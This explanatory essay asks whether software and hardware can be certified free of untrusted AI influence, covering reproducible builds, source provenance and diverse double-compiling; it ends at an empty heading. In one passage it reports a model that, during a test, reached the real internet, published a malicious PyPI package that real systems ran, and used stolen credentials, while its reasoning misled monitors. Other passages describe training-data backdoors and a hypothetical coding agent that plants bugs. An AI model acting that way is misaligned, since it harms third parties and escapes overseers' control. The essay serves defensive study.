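# Can a computing stack be certified free of influence from untrusted AI systems?

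## What certifying a computing stack free of AI influence would mean

A computing stack is everything a computer's behaviour depends on: its chips, its firmware (the small programs in the hardware that start it up), its operating system and applications, the tools that produced all of these, and the documents people used to design them. Certifying a stack free of untrusted AI influence means stating that no untrusted AI shaped it, or that any such influence stayed within known limits, and backing that statement with evidence another party can check. An untrusted AI is an AI system that may be working against its users.

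An AI system can come to deserve that label in several ways. An outsider can plant material in its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give language models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour. An insider can alter a model during its later training. A model can also pursue aims that nobody intended. For someone deciding whether to run a finished program, the cause matters less than what the AI touched while the program was being made.

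### One program and its layers

The program inside an electronic door lock, for example, begins as a one-page written specification. It says that the lock should open when the typed code matches the stored one, and that after three wrong codes it should refuse every code for five minutes. An AI could have drafted that page, or an engineer could have asked a chatbot how long the delay should be and copied the answer into it.

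A programmer then turns the page into source code, the form of a program that people read and write. An AI could have written some of the lines or commented on lines a person wrote. The source also relies on libraries, ready-made components that other people publish. Each library has its own specification and authors, and an AI may have helped produce it.

The next layer is the compiler, a program that translates source code into a binary, the machine code that runs. An AI could have contributed to the compiler, and a corrupted compiler can add malicious code that appears in no source file. Wheeler explains in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that even a complete analysis of the source will not find this code.

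The lock's maker publishes the binary, usually with a cryptographic hash and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, expects an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find two files with the same string, so a customer whose download gives the published hash has the published file. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature also gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both tools help detect changes made after the file is hashed and signed. If an AI agent ran the build or edited the build instructions before then, the signature covers its work along with everyone else's.

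Inside the lock, firmware starts the processor, an operating system loads the binary, and the processor executes it. Chips also begin as text, which engineers write in a specialised language to describe a circuit. Software converts this description into a layout, and a factory makes the chip from it. An AI could have influenced the description, the conversion software or the factory's systems.

The layers also depend on one another in a circle. An older compiler translated the current compiler's source code on a computer, and engineers had used other software to design that computer's chip. In an essay on trust, Changkun describes verification as a chain in which people inspect each layer with a tool from the layer below, and there is no bottom layer that inspects itself.

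An AI system can influence a stack directly or indirectly. With direct influence, the stack contains material the AI produced, such as code, a circuit, or a paragraph of the specification. With indirect influence, the AI changes what people or other tools put into the stack, and its own output need not be there. For example, *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. When an engineer rewrites a line because of the reviewer's comment, the program changes, but a search for AI-written text would not show it. Such changes are often improvements. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Banerjee and Aarne describe a slower and more diffuse form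 of indirect influence, in which a compromised AI system used daily across government departments shapes what those departments know and how they decide.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who asks for a lock "free of AI influence" may want assurance that the lock's binary matches its source, that no AI wrote the source, or that the lock does nothing harmful. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

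Outsiders can check whether a binary matches its source by repeating the build. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy of the result. They usually also need the build instructions and details of the build environment. The Reproducible Builds project describes the aim as an independently verifiable path from source to binary. A customer could compile the lock's source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the supplied binary.

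A matching build does not show what the code's author intended. In 2024 the compression library xz was found to contain a back door into servers that use ssh, a tool for logging in to remote machines. One stage of it existed only in the release archives, which the project's co-maintainer had created and signed after more than two years of useful contributions. Changkun points out that a reproducible build of those archives would have reproduced the back door. The signature was also genuine. The library was dangerous even though it may have been true that no AI wrote its source, since the account names a human maintainer as the culprit.

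Evidence of authorship has to come from records of who wrote what, when, and with which tools, because the source file does not contain that history. A contributor's name is only a claim that somebody attached. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel's maintainers deliberately flawed patches under two invented identities to see whether reviewers would notice. If a person can submit patches under an invented identity, a human name on a patch cannot show that a human wrote it. Even a perfect authorship record would cover only direct influence. For example, it would list the engineer as the author of the five-minute delay.

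Whether code is harmless depends on how it behaves, not on who wrote it. Tests, expert review and formal verification (a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) therefore apply equally to code from a person and code from an AI. The difficulty is that somebody must first write down what counts as harm. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* distinguishes safety properties, which typically assert that a system will not perform some undesirable behaviour, from security properties, which are subtler and which a list of forbidden behaviours cannot capture. For example, "the lock never opens for a wrong code" is a safety property. Whether a bystander can learn anything about the stored code from the lock's responses depends on information flow, and a lock could meet the first requirement while failing badly on the second.

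### The strict meaning of "no influence"

Research on information flow has produced an exact definition of having no influence. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted a simple way to state which users of a system must not affect which others. They called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea later provided a formal basis for military rules that keep information at different security levels apart.

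The definition treats a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands. Let *w* be a history, that is, a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a user and a command, beginning from the machine's initial state. Write view(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after that history, and purge(*G*, *w*) for the same history with every command from group *G* struck out. Group *G* does not interfere with group *H* exactly when

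view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*)), for every history *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

Goguen and Meseguer intended the approach for manual systems as well as computers, so it can also describe a team building a lock. In this case, *G* contains only the untrusted AI, *H* contains the lock's owners, and each step of the lock's development is a command. If the AI wrote the routine that compares the two codes, purging its steps from the history yields a lock without that routine, and the owners see something different. If the AI only reviewed the code, purging its steps brings back a bug that it pointed out. In both cases, the equation fails because the AI was useful.

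The equation has to hold for every history. It could hold for one in which the AI hands over the same routine the programmer would have written anyway. But in other histories the AI hands over something else, and a team that uses it would build a different lock. The condition can therefore be met only if nothing the AI does can affect the product, in which case the team has not had its help.

Proving the condition would be hard even for a team that believed it had ignored the AI. An analyst can work out from an operating system's code what each command does, and so can reason about what would have happened if different commands had been run. Nobody has a comparable description of how an engineer responds to a chatbot's answer. Goguen and Meseguer note that users presumably also get information in ways outside the system, which they do not try to model. Much indirect influence travels in those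 ways.

The same theory offers weaker conditions. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 paper also defines noninterference for a group using a particular set of commands, so a policy can require that an AI's attempts to alter release files have no effect while allowing it to comment on drafts. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 SRI report, extends this work to policies in which influence may pass along some routes and not others. Under such a policy, an AI might influence a human reviewer, and the reviewer might influence the release, provided that no path from the AI to the release bypasses the reviewer. The policy restricts only the route and does not ensure that the reviewer catches anything.

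The condition to certify depends on who needs the certificate. Goguen and Meseguer start with the security needs of a system's users, then state those needs formally, model the system, and prove that the model satisfies the statement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. An organisation that fears a hidden back door needs a different certificate from one that wants no AI-written text in its archive, and a proof made for one may be of no use to the other.

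### Why the question is live

Excluding AI from the stack would now mean leaving out more than a few unusual components. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports a similar share at Google. Code can also come from an AI that nobody downstream chose to use, as happened during a test of one of Anthropic's models.

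Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had not known existed. The package collected that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems.

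Anthropic at first described the episode as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), blaming recklessness and biased reasoning. Throughout the run, the model had mostly described its surroundings as simulated. But when researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model one item at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the items probably indicated a real system. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change what the model did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

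The damage was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them, and it found no attempt at concealment. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI can publish a component in a public repository without any person deciding to, but poor evidence that models secretly plant code in other people's software. A company that bans its own programmers from using AI tools still downloads from such repositories. The model's own account is also an unreliable guide to what it did. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed this case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

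An essay on AI integrity by Banerjee imagines that in late 2028, AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the top US technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers have poisoned the training data of a leading coding agent, so it adds subtle, exploitable bugs whenever it detects an American codebase. The rate of these bugs is within the normal range for AI-written software. The developer discovers the tampering nine months after releasing the agent. By then the agent has written nearly all new code and nobody can tell which parts are safe, so government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch.

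Banerjee doubts part of this story. Bad behaviour that appears in every American codebase would quite plausibly come to light in testing before release, and a rarer trigger would be easier to hide but would reach fewer systems. But the problem at the end of the story is the same whatever the trigger. Rebuilding the affected programs would only show that their binaries match their source, which was never in doubt. Authorship records would mark nearly everything written in those nine months as suspect. Reviewers would still have to examine each program's behaviour for flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. The Linux maintainers faced a small version of that task after the Minnesota affair. Changkun reports that they went back over 435 commits and marked 39 for removal.

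## Checking that a program matches its source with reproducible builds

Most people who use free software install binaries that somebody else compiled. Reading the source would not tell them whether a binary came from it. Even the people who compiled the binaries do not really know, according to Levsen (2026) in *reproduce.debian.net*. A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a binary came from its source.

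### A rebuild step by step

Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, publishes enough information for anyone to check its packages this way. Its members take programs from the original developers, compile them on Debian's build machines and publish the results as packages. For each build, the machine also writes a .buildinfo file, which records the environment, including the versions of the compiler and libraries. A rebuild must use the same source and build instructions, which are in the source package, and the same environment, which the .buildinfo file describes.

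A program called rebuilderd monitors the archive from which Debian's users download packages. For each package, it uses the .buildinfo file to recreate the build environment in an isolated system, compiles the source again, and compares the new package with the one in the archive. Independent rebuilders can compare their results by exchanging hashes.

If the hashes differ, somebody has to find out why, usually with diffoscope, which looks inside both packages and locates the files, lines or bytes that differ. Most causes are harmless, but Levsen's list of common ones ends with a reminder that back doors might be among them.

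Matching hashes from separate builds rule out tampering during compilation on only one of the machines. Suppose an AI agent controlled one of Debian's build machines and added code during compilation. A rebuild on someone else's machine would lack that code, so the hashes would differ unless the agent had added the same code there. But the hashes would still match if the agent had changed the source or build instructions that every rebuilder starts from, or if all the rebuilders used the same corrupted compiler.

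The check therefore works only to the extent that the rebuilders are independent of the original builder and of one another. In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six installations of rebuilderd for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more, and he asked whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

### Why honest builds come out different

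Compilers and packaging tools tend to record details of the build in their output, which can make two builds of the same source differ. The most common such detail is a timestamp. For example, one build of an Android Bible app contained the text "built 02/05/21 10:49:23", and a rebuild of the same source contained a date four weeks later. Developers can prevent this by making the tools use a fixed date, which many tools read from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the system clock.

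Compilers write the full path of the working directory into debugging information, so a binary built in Alice's home directory differs from one built in Bob's (Nesbitt, 2026, *reproducible builds in language package managers*). Rebuilders can avoid this by using the same directory as the original builder, or a tool can replace the recorded path with a standard one.

File order can change a build's output because different filesystems list the same files in different orders and archiving tools keep the order they receive. Sorting the names first solves this. To find packages that don't sort file names, the Reproducible Builds project wrote disorderfs, which shuffles directory listings during tests. Language settings, file permissions and parallel jobs that finish in a different order can also change the output, and a single unfixed cause is enough to make the hashes differ.

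Some reproducibility failures need individual attention. In early 2026, a developer noticed that the GNOME desktop's clock program was no longer reproducible because its sound files contained varying serial numbers. Switching to another audio converter fixed the problem, according to Reproducible Builds. A widely used Rust component can generate random numbers during the build, which guarantees a mismatch.

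Security features can also make builds hard to reproduce. The Linux kernel can check signatures on its add-on modules. If each build creates a new signing key, no two builds match. If the developers instead reuse one secret key, outsiders cannot repeat the build. Reproducible Builds describes a proposal by Thomas Weißschuh to have the kernel check the modules' hashes instead of signatures.

Developers have been working to make builds reproducible for more than a decade. By May 2026, Debian's contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs and had 262 patches waiting. They had sent most of their fixes to the upstream developers.

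### Rebuilding the packages people install

Debian has two public services that test reproducibility, and their results mean different things. The older one, tests.reproducible-builds.org, builds packages under deliberately varied conditions to find anything that might change the output. If two test builds match, the build process is stable. However, the service doesn't compare them with the package that Debian's users download. If a compromised build machine had added a back door to that package, both test builds would be clean and would still match each other.

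The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, has run since 2024 and uses rebuilderd to test the downloadable package itself. It tries to repeat Debian's original build as closely as possible, without looking for further sources of variation. This is more lenient in one respect, because a package that records its build path will pass if the rebuilder uses the same path. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) acknowledges that some people call this the easy test, but argues that it is the one that matters to users, who want to know whether the binaries they run can be reproduced.

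### Debian's rule and the current figures

On 9 May 2026, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. New versions of packages enter an area called unstable and then migrate to testing, from which Debian prepares its next release, codenamed forky. Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the migration software now blocks new packages that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce, and packages already in testing that are no longer reproducible.

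The rule has exceptions. Maintainers who cannot fix a package may ask the release team to let it through, and the team can also ignore results from particular processor types. Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible may stay for now. Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one, and expects allowlists to cover the hardest cases until those cases can be fixed.

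Levsen's figures for forky, from the day the rule took effect, vary by processor type:

| Packages for | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any processor (all) | 98.3% | 419 |
| 64-bit PCs and servers (amd64) | 97.2% | 512 |
| 64-bit Arm (arm64) | 97.7% | 408 |
| 32-bit Arm (armhf) | 97.1% | 507 |
| 32-bit PCs (i386) | 97.0% | 523 |
| IBM POWER (ppc64el) | 91.1% | 531 |
| RISC-V (riscv64) | 91.6% | 338 |

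RISC-V had one of the lowest rates but the fewest failures, perhaps because the rebuilders had not yet processed all of its packages. Trixie, the stable release that most users run, was somewhat behind forky, at 95.6 per cent on amd64. Its security updates reached only 82.7 per cent. That figure reflects just 15 failing source packages, but users are urged to install security updates quickly.

Each computer has its own rate of reproducible packages, since nobody installs the whole archive. Levsen gives the example of a computer on which debian-repro-status found that 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, which means 97.35 per cent were. For each reproducible package, the owner has evidence that somebody rebuilt the same file from Debian's source. The other 60 may be harmless, but the owner would have to trust Debian's build machines for them. The percentage also gives every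 package equal weight, although a back door in the kernel would matter far more than one in a game.

In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that a standard container image (a minimal system for running other software) of Debian unstable had become completely reproducible, and that an upload of Debian's installer could be reproduced for the first time. The same report describes a demonstration tool called repro-threshold, which intercepts each download and allows installation only if enough rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced the package. This would let users set a rule for their own machines, separate from Debian's rule for what enters a release.

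Other projects vary widely in how much of their software is reproducible. Reproducible Builds reported in July 2025 that 99.5 per cent of the 3,319 source packages in SUSE's next enterprise system were reproducible, after the company had made this an official goal. Reproducibility was much rarer in Oreofe Solarin's sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building a Docker container image. Only 56 per cent produced an image, and 2.7 per cent of those images were reproducible without changes to the build configuration. With changes, 78.7 per cent were still not reproducible.

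### Python packages and Android apps

Debian's rates reflect years of repairs. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried the same kind of check on PyPI, where many package authors have done nothing to prepare for it. They collected up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 popular packages and removed every release with compiled components, because these are harder to reproduce, leaving 10,449 releases. They then used two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, to try to locate each release's source, work out how to build it and produce a new package.

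Macaron built 68.0 per cent of the 10,449 releases and oss-rebuild built 56.5 per cent. Only 15.4 per cent of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of oss-rebuild's were byte-for-byte identical to the package on PyPI, so each tool reproduced about one in ten of all the releases.

Most of the differences were in files that describe the package rather than in its code. One such file records the name and version of the tool that made the package. Another lists the hash of every other file, so a change to any of those files also changes the list. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that converts each package into a description without these details and then compares the descriptions. By this comparison, 60.2 per cent of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9 per cent of oss-rebuild's were equivalent to the originals. These percentages cover only rebuilds that demonstrably started from the same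 Python source. The equivalent rebuilds make up about 34 and 42 per cent of all the releases, respectively.

A judgement of equivalence is weaker evidence than a matching hash because it depends on the rules for what to ignore. If a rule ignored something that affected the program's behaviour, a malicious change could pass. Dietrich and White consider this concern largely unjustified, since they designed the rules to discard only harmless details, but they checked the rules by careful review, not machine proof. They also point out that a strict comparison would raise an alarm for the vast majority of releases, and engineers who see mostly false alarms stop reading them. That is a good reason to use daleq4py to decide what to examine first, but anyone relying on its verdict as a certificate would also need to trust its rules.

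The figures are much higher for F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself, but they measure whether builds that once matched still match later. For *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) selected 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible between 2018 and 2026, and left out 16,263 that had failed. They rebuilt 15,831 of the selected versions (83.7 per cent), and 94 per cent of these were still identical to the originals. About 79 per cent of the selected versions therefore passed both stages.

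The researchers worked harder than an ordinary user would, recreating four generations of F-Droid's build system and correcting some environments by hand. Even so, missing dependencies caused about 76 per cent of the failed builds, which suggests that some software becomes hard to rebuild as it ages.

The gap between 94 per cent and 15 or 19 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a difference between Python and Android themselves. The F-Droid sample contained only past successes, each with a written build recipe, while the tools in the PyPI study had to infer the recipe for packages that may never have been reproducible. In both studies, many attempts failed before producing anything to compare.

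F-Droid also checks some apps before publication. If a developer supplies a signed binary and marks the app as reproducible, F-Droid compiles the source and publishes the app only if its build matches the developer's, so both parties vouch for the same file. F-Droid's other check, a server that rebuilds apps after publication, offers less assurance. Nanni and colleagues note that the server would add strong guarantees only if someone other than F-Droid ran it, and no independent party does yet.

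### Where the source came from

A rebuild takes the source as given, so it cannot catch a back door that is already in the source, like the one in xz. Projects on GitHub can offer two source archives for each release. GitHub generates one from the public repository, and the developers can make and upload another, which can differ from the repository. Part of the xz back door was only in the uploaded archives, so someone reading the repository would not have found that part.

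Proving that the archive came from the real developers would not have helped. In *New supply-chain security tool*, a mailing-list discussion soon after the discovery, one participant called the upstream signature overrated and argued that knowing what is in the code matters more than knowing who supplied it. Another replied that the most anyone could realistically verify was that code came from upstream. Debian still uses such archives. Nussbaum (2026) notes in *Include git commit id and git tree id* that Debian's xz 5.8.2 package comes from the handmade one.

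Lucas Nussbaum, a Debian developer, built a service called debaudit to check the step before compilation. One of its tests downloads the upstream archive again and compares it with Debian's copy. The other tries to recreate Debian's source package from the repository where its maintainers prepare it. According to a message from Nussbaum, 22,016 packages, or 57 per cent, had archives bit-for-bit identical to upstream's in January 2026. Others had the same contents but were packaged differently. According to another message in the same thread, about 8 per cent could not be shown to match upstream, and debaudit could verify about 75 per cent of source packages against the maintainers' repositories, leaving some 7,000 unverified.

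These were early results from a service that still needed debugging, and a mismatch does not prove an attack. Nussbaum found 815 packages whose archive recorded a different point in the project's history than a freshly downloaded copy did, and traced some mismatches of this kind to ordinary repacking. An exact copy of upstream's archive will pass the comparison even if that archive contains a back door, as it did with xz.

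Catching that case requires comparing the release with upstream's public repository, and it is hard to know which version to compare. A repository stores a project's history as a series of commits, each recording one state of the files. Developers usually attach a tag, such as "1.5.2", to the commit they release, but they can tag the wrong commit or move the tag later. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examines 85 releases of 28 Java packages for which the original build and a rebuild by Google or Oracle had used different source. For three of the packages, the two builds appeared to have started from different commits.

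The more common cause was source code that tools generate during the build, which may not be in the repository. When Dietrich and Hassanshahi built one of these projects ten times, the generated code varied between builds. A reviewer comparing such a release with its repository will find unexplained code even if nobody has tampered with anything.

VCAligner, a tool from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, finds the commit that corresponds to a release by indexing the contents of files throughout a repository's history instead of relying on tags. It then sorts the remaining differences into files that exist only in the release and files whose contents have changed. In a test on 2,984 popular PyPI packages, summarised by Reproducible Builds, matching by tag appeared to work for 85 per cent, but the other 15 per cent left auditors with more than 10.3 million commits to examine. VCAligner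 cut that total to fewer than 65,000.

In a case like xz, comparing the release archive with the public repository would point a reviewer to the material that only the archive contained. It would not flag the parts of the back door that were in both.

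## Detecting a corrupted compiler with diverse double-compiling

Independent rebuilds cannot expose a corrupted compiler that every rebuilder uses. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler describes a test for this case called diverse double-compiling (DDC), which uses a second compiler to check whether the first compiler's binary matches its source.

### The trusting trust attack

Paul Karger and Roger Schell gave the first public description of the problem in a 1974 US Air Force evaluation of Multics, an early operating system for shared computers. They pointed out that the compiler for the PL/I language was itself written in PL/I, so an older copy had to compile each new version. A trap door in the compiler's binary could therefore maintain itself through every recompilation. Wheeler quotes their view that such trap doors were more complex than others but "quite practical to implement".

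Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a corrupted C compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. When the compiler recognised the Unix login program, it added a hidden way in for Thompson. When it recognised the source of the C compiler, it added both alterations to the new binary. Thompson could then remove them from the source, and each compiler binary would still pass them on to the next.

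After that, reading source code could not reveal the attack, because the hidden code existed only in binaries. The login program's source had always been clean, and the compiler's source was clean again. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool people use to inspect a binary.

Thompson tried the compiler on another group at Bell Labs. Because of a bug, it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying broke, but Thompson is not sure that they ever understood what they had found. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this account, which corrects the dissertation's earlier report that nobody ever detected the compiler.

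Criminals have since tampered with widely used compilers. In 2009, a virus called Win32.Induc altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, unknowingly put malicious code into their apps. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps contained the code.

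The obvious remedies do not work against Thompson's version. Recompiling the compiler from clean source still uses the corrupted binary. Many compiler developers have the compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the result stops changing, but a corrupted compiler can pass this check by copying itself, corruption included. Modern compilers are so large that comparing the binary with the source by hand is impractical. A second compiler could translate the same source, but its output would normally differ from the first one's even if both compilers were uncorrupted, and no general method can decide whether two different binaries always behave alike.

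### Compiling twice

DDC avoids this last difficulty by adding another round of compiling. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler named it, proved that it works under stated conditions, and tested it.

In his notation, *c* stands for a compiler's binary and *s* for its source code:

- cA is the compiler under test, and sA is the source it supposedly came from.
- cP is its parent, the compiler that supposedly translated sA into cA, and sP is the parent's source.
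- cT is the trusted compiler, a different one that is able to compile sP.

If compile(*s*, *c*) means the binary that results when compiler *c* translates source *s*, the test consists of two compilations:

stage1 = compile(sP, cT)

stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)

The tester then compares stage2 with cA, bit by bit. If they are identical, cA passes.

The parent is often an earlier release of the same compiler. Many developers also use the finished compiler to compile its own source before they publish it. In that case, sP and sA are the same, and the tester compiles one source twice.

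The test does not require different compilers to produce the same binary. People often object that they never do, and Wheeler lists this objection among the misconceptions that are hardest to shake. The trusted compiler's output, stage1, will almost certainly differ from cP, but both are translations of sP, so they should do the same thing when they run. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different machine code, and both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another binary, so stage1 and cP should produce the same bits when each translates sA.

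Suppose that cA contains hidden code like Thompson's, which it inherited from cP. The tester never runs cP. Instead, the trusted compiler builds stage1 from the parent's clean source, so stage1 has no hidden code to pass on to stage2. The comparison fails because cA contains the hidden code and stage2 doesn't.

Wheeler recommends repeating the original build before DDC, by compiling sA with cP and checking that the result is cA. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but the check helps show whether the tester is missing a detail of the original build, such as a setting or a directory name. Without that detail, even an uncorrupted compiler would fail DDC.

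### What the proofs assume

The dissertation contains three proofs in formal logic. A program called prover9 found them, and another, ivy, checked every step.

The main proof concerns a pass. It concludes that if stage2 equals cA, then cA corresponds exactly to sA, meaning that the binary does what the source specifies and nothing more, less or different. It relies on two assumptions about the compilers:

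- The trusted compiler translates sP accurately.
- The source sP describes a compiler that, once accurately translated, will translate sA accurately.

The first assumption implies that stage1 is a faithful version of sP. The second implies that stage1 translates sA accurately, so stage2 is a faithful version of sA. If cA is bit-for-bit identical to stage2, then cA is also a faithful version of sA.

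The trusted compiler may be slow, buggy, or even malicious towards other programs, provided it translates this one program correctly. Wheeler calls something trusted when there is justified confidence that it contains nothing hidden that would affect the test. The same requirement applies to the computer that runs the test, the program that compares the files, and the way the tester obtained cA. For example, a corrupted operating system could give the tester a clean file to examine while running a different one.

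A second proof shows that an uncorrupted compiler will pass the test. It needs more assumptions, including that cP produced cA from sA and that cP matches its source. cP's source must also describe a compiler that always produces the same output from sA, whichever machine it runs on. The remaining proof shows that cP matches its source if an earlier compiler translated that source accurately.

If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption of the second proof is false, but the proof does not identify which. The compiler may be corrupt, or somebody may have forgotten a build setting. Even a faithful binary can fail the comparison, for instance if someone added unused bytes to its end. Unlike a match, which supports a definite conclusion, a mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate.

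That conclusion deserves only as much confidence as the trusted compiler, which testers can seldom prove clean. In practice, Wheeler says, passing the test is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one".

### One pass and one failure

Wheeler demonstrated both outcomes with a pair of small Lisp compilers that Goerigk, a researcher on compiler correctness, had written to study the attack. One was correct and the other deliberately corrupted. They produced identical code for an ordinary factorial program. Each also reproduced itself when given the correct compiler's source, so repeated self-compilation would not have distinguished them. But they produced different code for a tiny login program. The correct compiler's output contained the phrase "this is the correct login", while the corrupted compiler's output contained "incorrect" instead.

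For the test, the correct compiler's source served as both sP and sA. The trusted compiler, an existing Lisp system called GNU Clisp, translated the source to make stage1, and stage1 translated the same source to make stage2.

The result was identical to the correct compiler's binary, which therefore passed, but differed from the corrupted one. A line-by-line comparison showed about 270 extra lines in the corrupted binary, including a copy of the login program's source and a replacement for it. An uncorrupted compiler would not need to look for a login program, so in this case the extra lines also showed why the binaries differed. The assumption about origin had failed, because the corrupted binary had not come from the source it was supposed to match.

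These compilers are tiny, so the difference was easy to read. In a large compiler, someone might have to trace a few unexplained bytes among millions.

### Trials on working C compilers

The trials on C compilers showed how hard that tracing can be. Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, as the trusted one. At first the binaries did not match. After much effort he found two innocent causes. A bug made tcc choose a longer form of certain instructions when it had compiled itself, and tcc also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which then held whatever was already in memory. After he made small changes to tcc's source to avoid both problems, the binaries were identical.

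GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain that led to the binary under test, so a corrupt GCC could have corrupted both sides of the comparison. So although the trial shows that the procedure works on a real compiler, it adds little evidence that this copy of tcc was clean.

The trial on GCC itself was more independent, because the trusted compiler was Intel's icc. Wheeler and a colleague had wanted to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a popular version of Linux. They gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how the binary was built, even though an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, tried to help. Wheeler instead compiled a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 and kept all the details of the build. He chose an old version partly because icc could not easily compile several newer ones.

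Once again, the first results differed. GCC's build instructions were supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but they reused an old copy of one library, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two compilers. After he corrected the instructions, the DDC result matched the compiler under test exactly.

This showed that the test can handle an industrial compiler, but it did not certify a copy of GCC that anyone was using. The test covered only the C compiler, not the assembler, the linker or the operating system, any of which could also insert code. A tester can include them by treating them as parts of the compiler, but then needs the source of each one and a trusted way to build it.

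As far as Wheeler knows, the method's first publicly acknowledged use by others was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler designed as a starting point for building other software. At a 2019 meeting, developers from the Linux distributions Guix, Nix and Debian started with three different major versions of GCC and produced bit-for-bit identical copies of Mes. They later got the same result with tcc, according to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), which calls this an early step.

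Wheeler agrees that the GNU Mes rebuild was an application of DDC but thinks it adds only limited confidence. Three of the trusted compilers were versions of GCC, and the distributions share many components, including the Linux kernel. Cascadian (2020), in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, accepted the point and called for more varied compilers and operating systems in future tests.

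DDC was still not routine in 2023. That November, the software researcher Martin Monperrus wrote to a mailing list looking for a ready-to-use package system that applied it to GCC. Andrius replied, in *diverse double-compilation*, that the comparison is unnecessary because anyone who has used a trusted compiler to build a new one already has a compiler to trust and can simply use that.

Wheeler answers this argument in his dissertation. If everyone always builds from one trusted compiler, an attacker needs to corrupt only that compiler. With DDC, the attacker must corrupt both the compiler under test and every trusted compiler that anyone uses to check it. Wheeler also points out that other people can run the check after a compiler's release, without changing how its makers build or distribute it. Andrius's approach may suit somebody building a system from scratch, but DDC is more useful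 to somebody who already depends on a binary and wants to know whether it is sound.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that reviewers can study a compiler's source instead of its binary, but the source may itself specify unwanted behaviour. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that DDC could not typically detect this kind of behaviour. If a compiler's source specifies that it should add such code, a binary that does so matches its source.

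The review must also cover the parent's source, sP, because the main proof assumes that it describes a compiler that will translate sA accurately. The review may also have to cover earlier releases, because if hidden code appeared in the source of one release and disappeared from the next, the later binary could still inherit it from the earlier one. Someone who had read only the oldest and newest versions would miss it. Wheeler considers it safest to run DDC on every release before using that release to compile anything.

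A DDC result applies only to the exact files tested, which testers can identify by publishing their hashes. DDC also requires source code. A company could let an outside organisation run DDC on its private source, but customers who cannot read that source would gain little from learning that the binary matches it. Wheeler suggests that governments or other trusted bodies could test important compilers and publish the results, since few users will want to do the work themselves.

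### If one AI helped write both compilers

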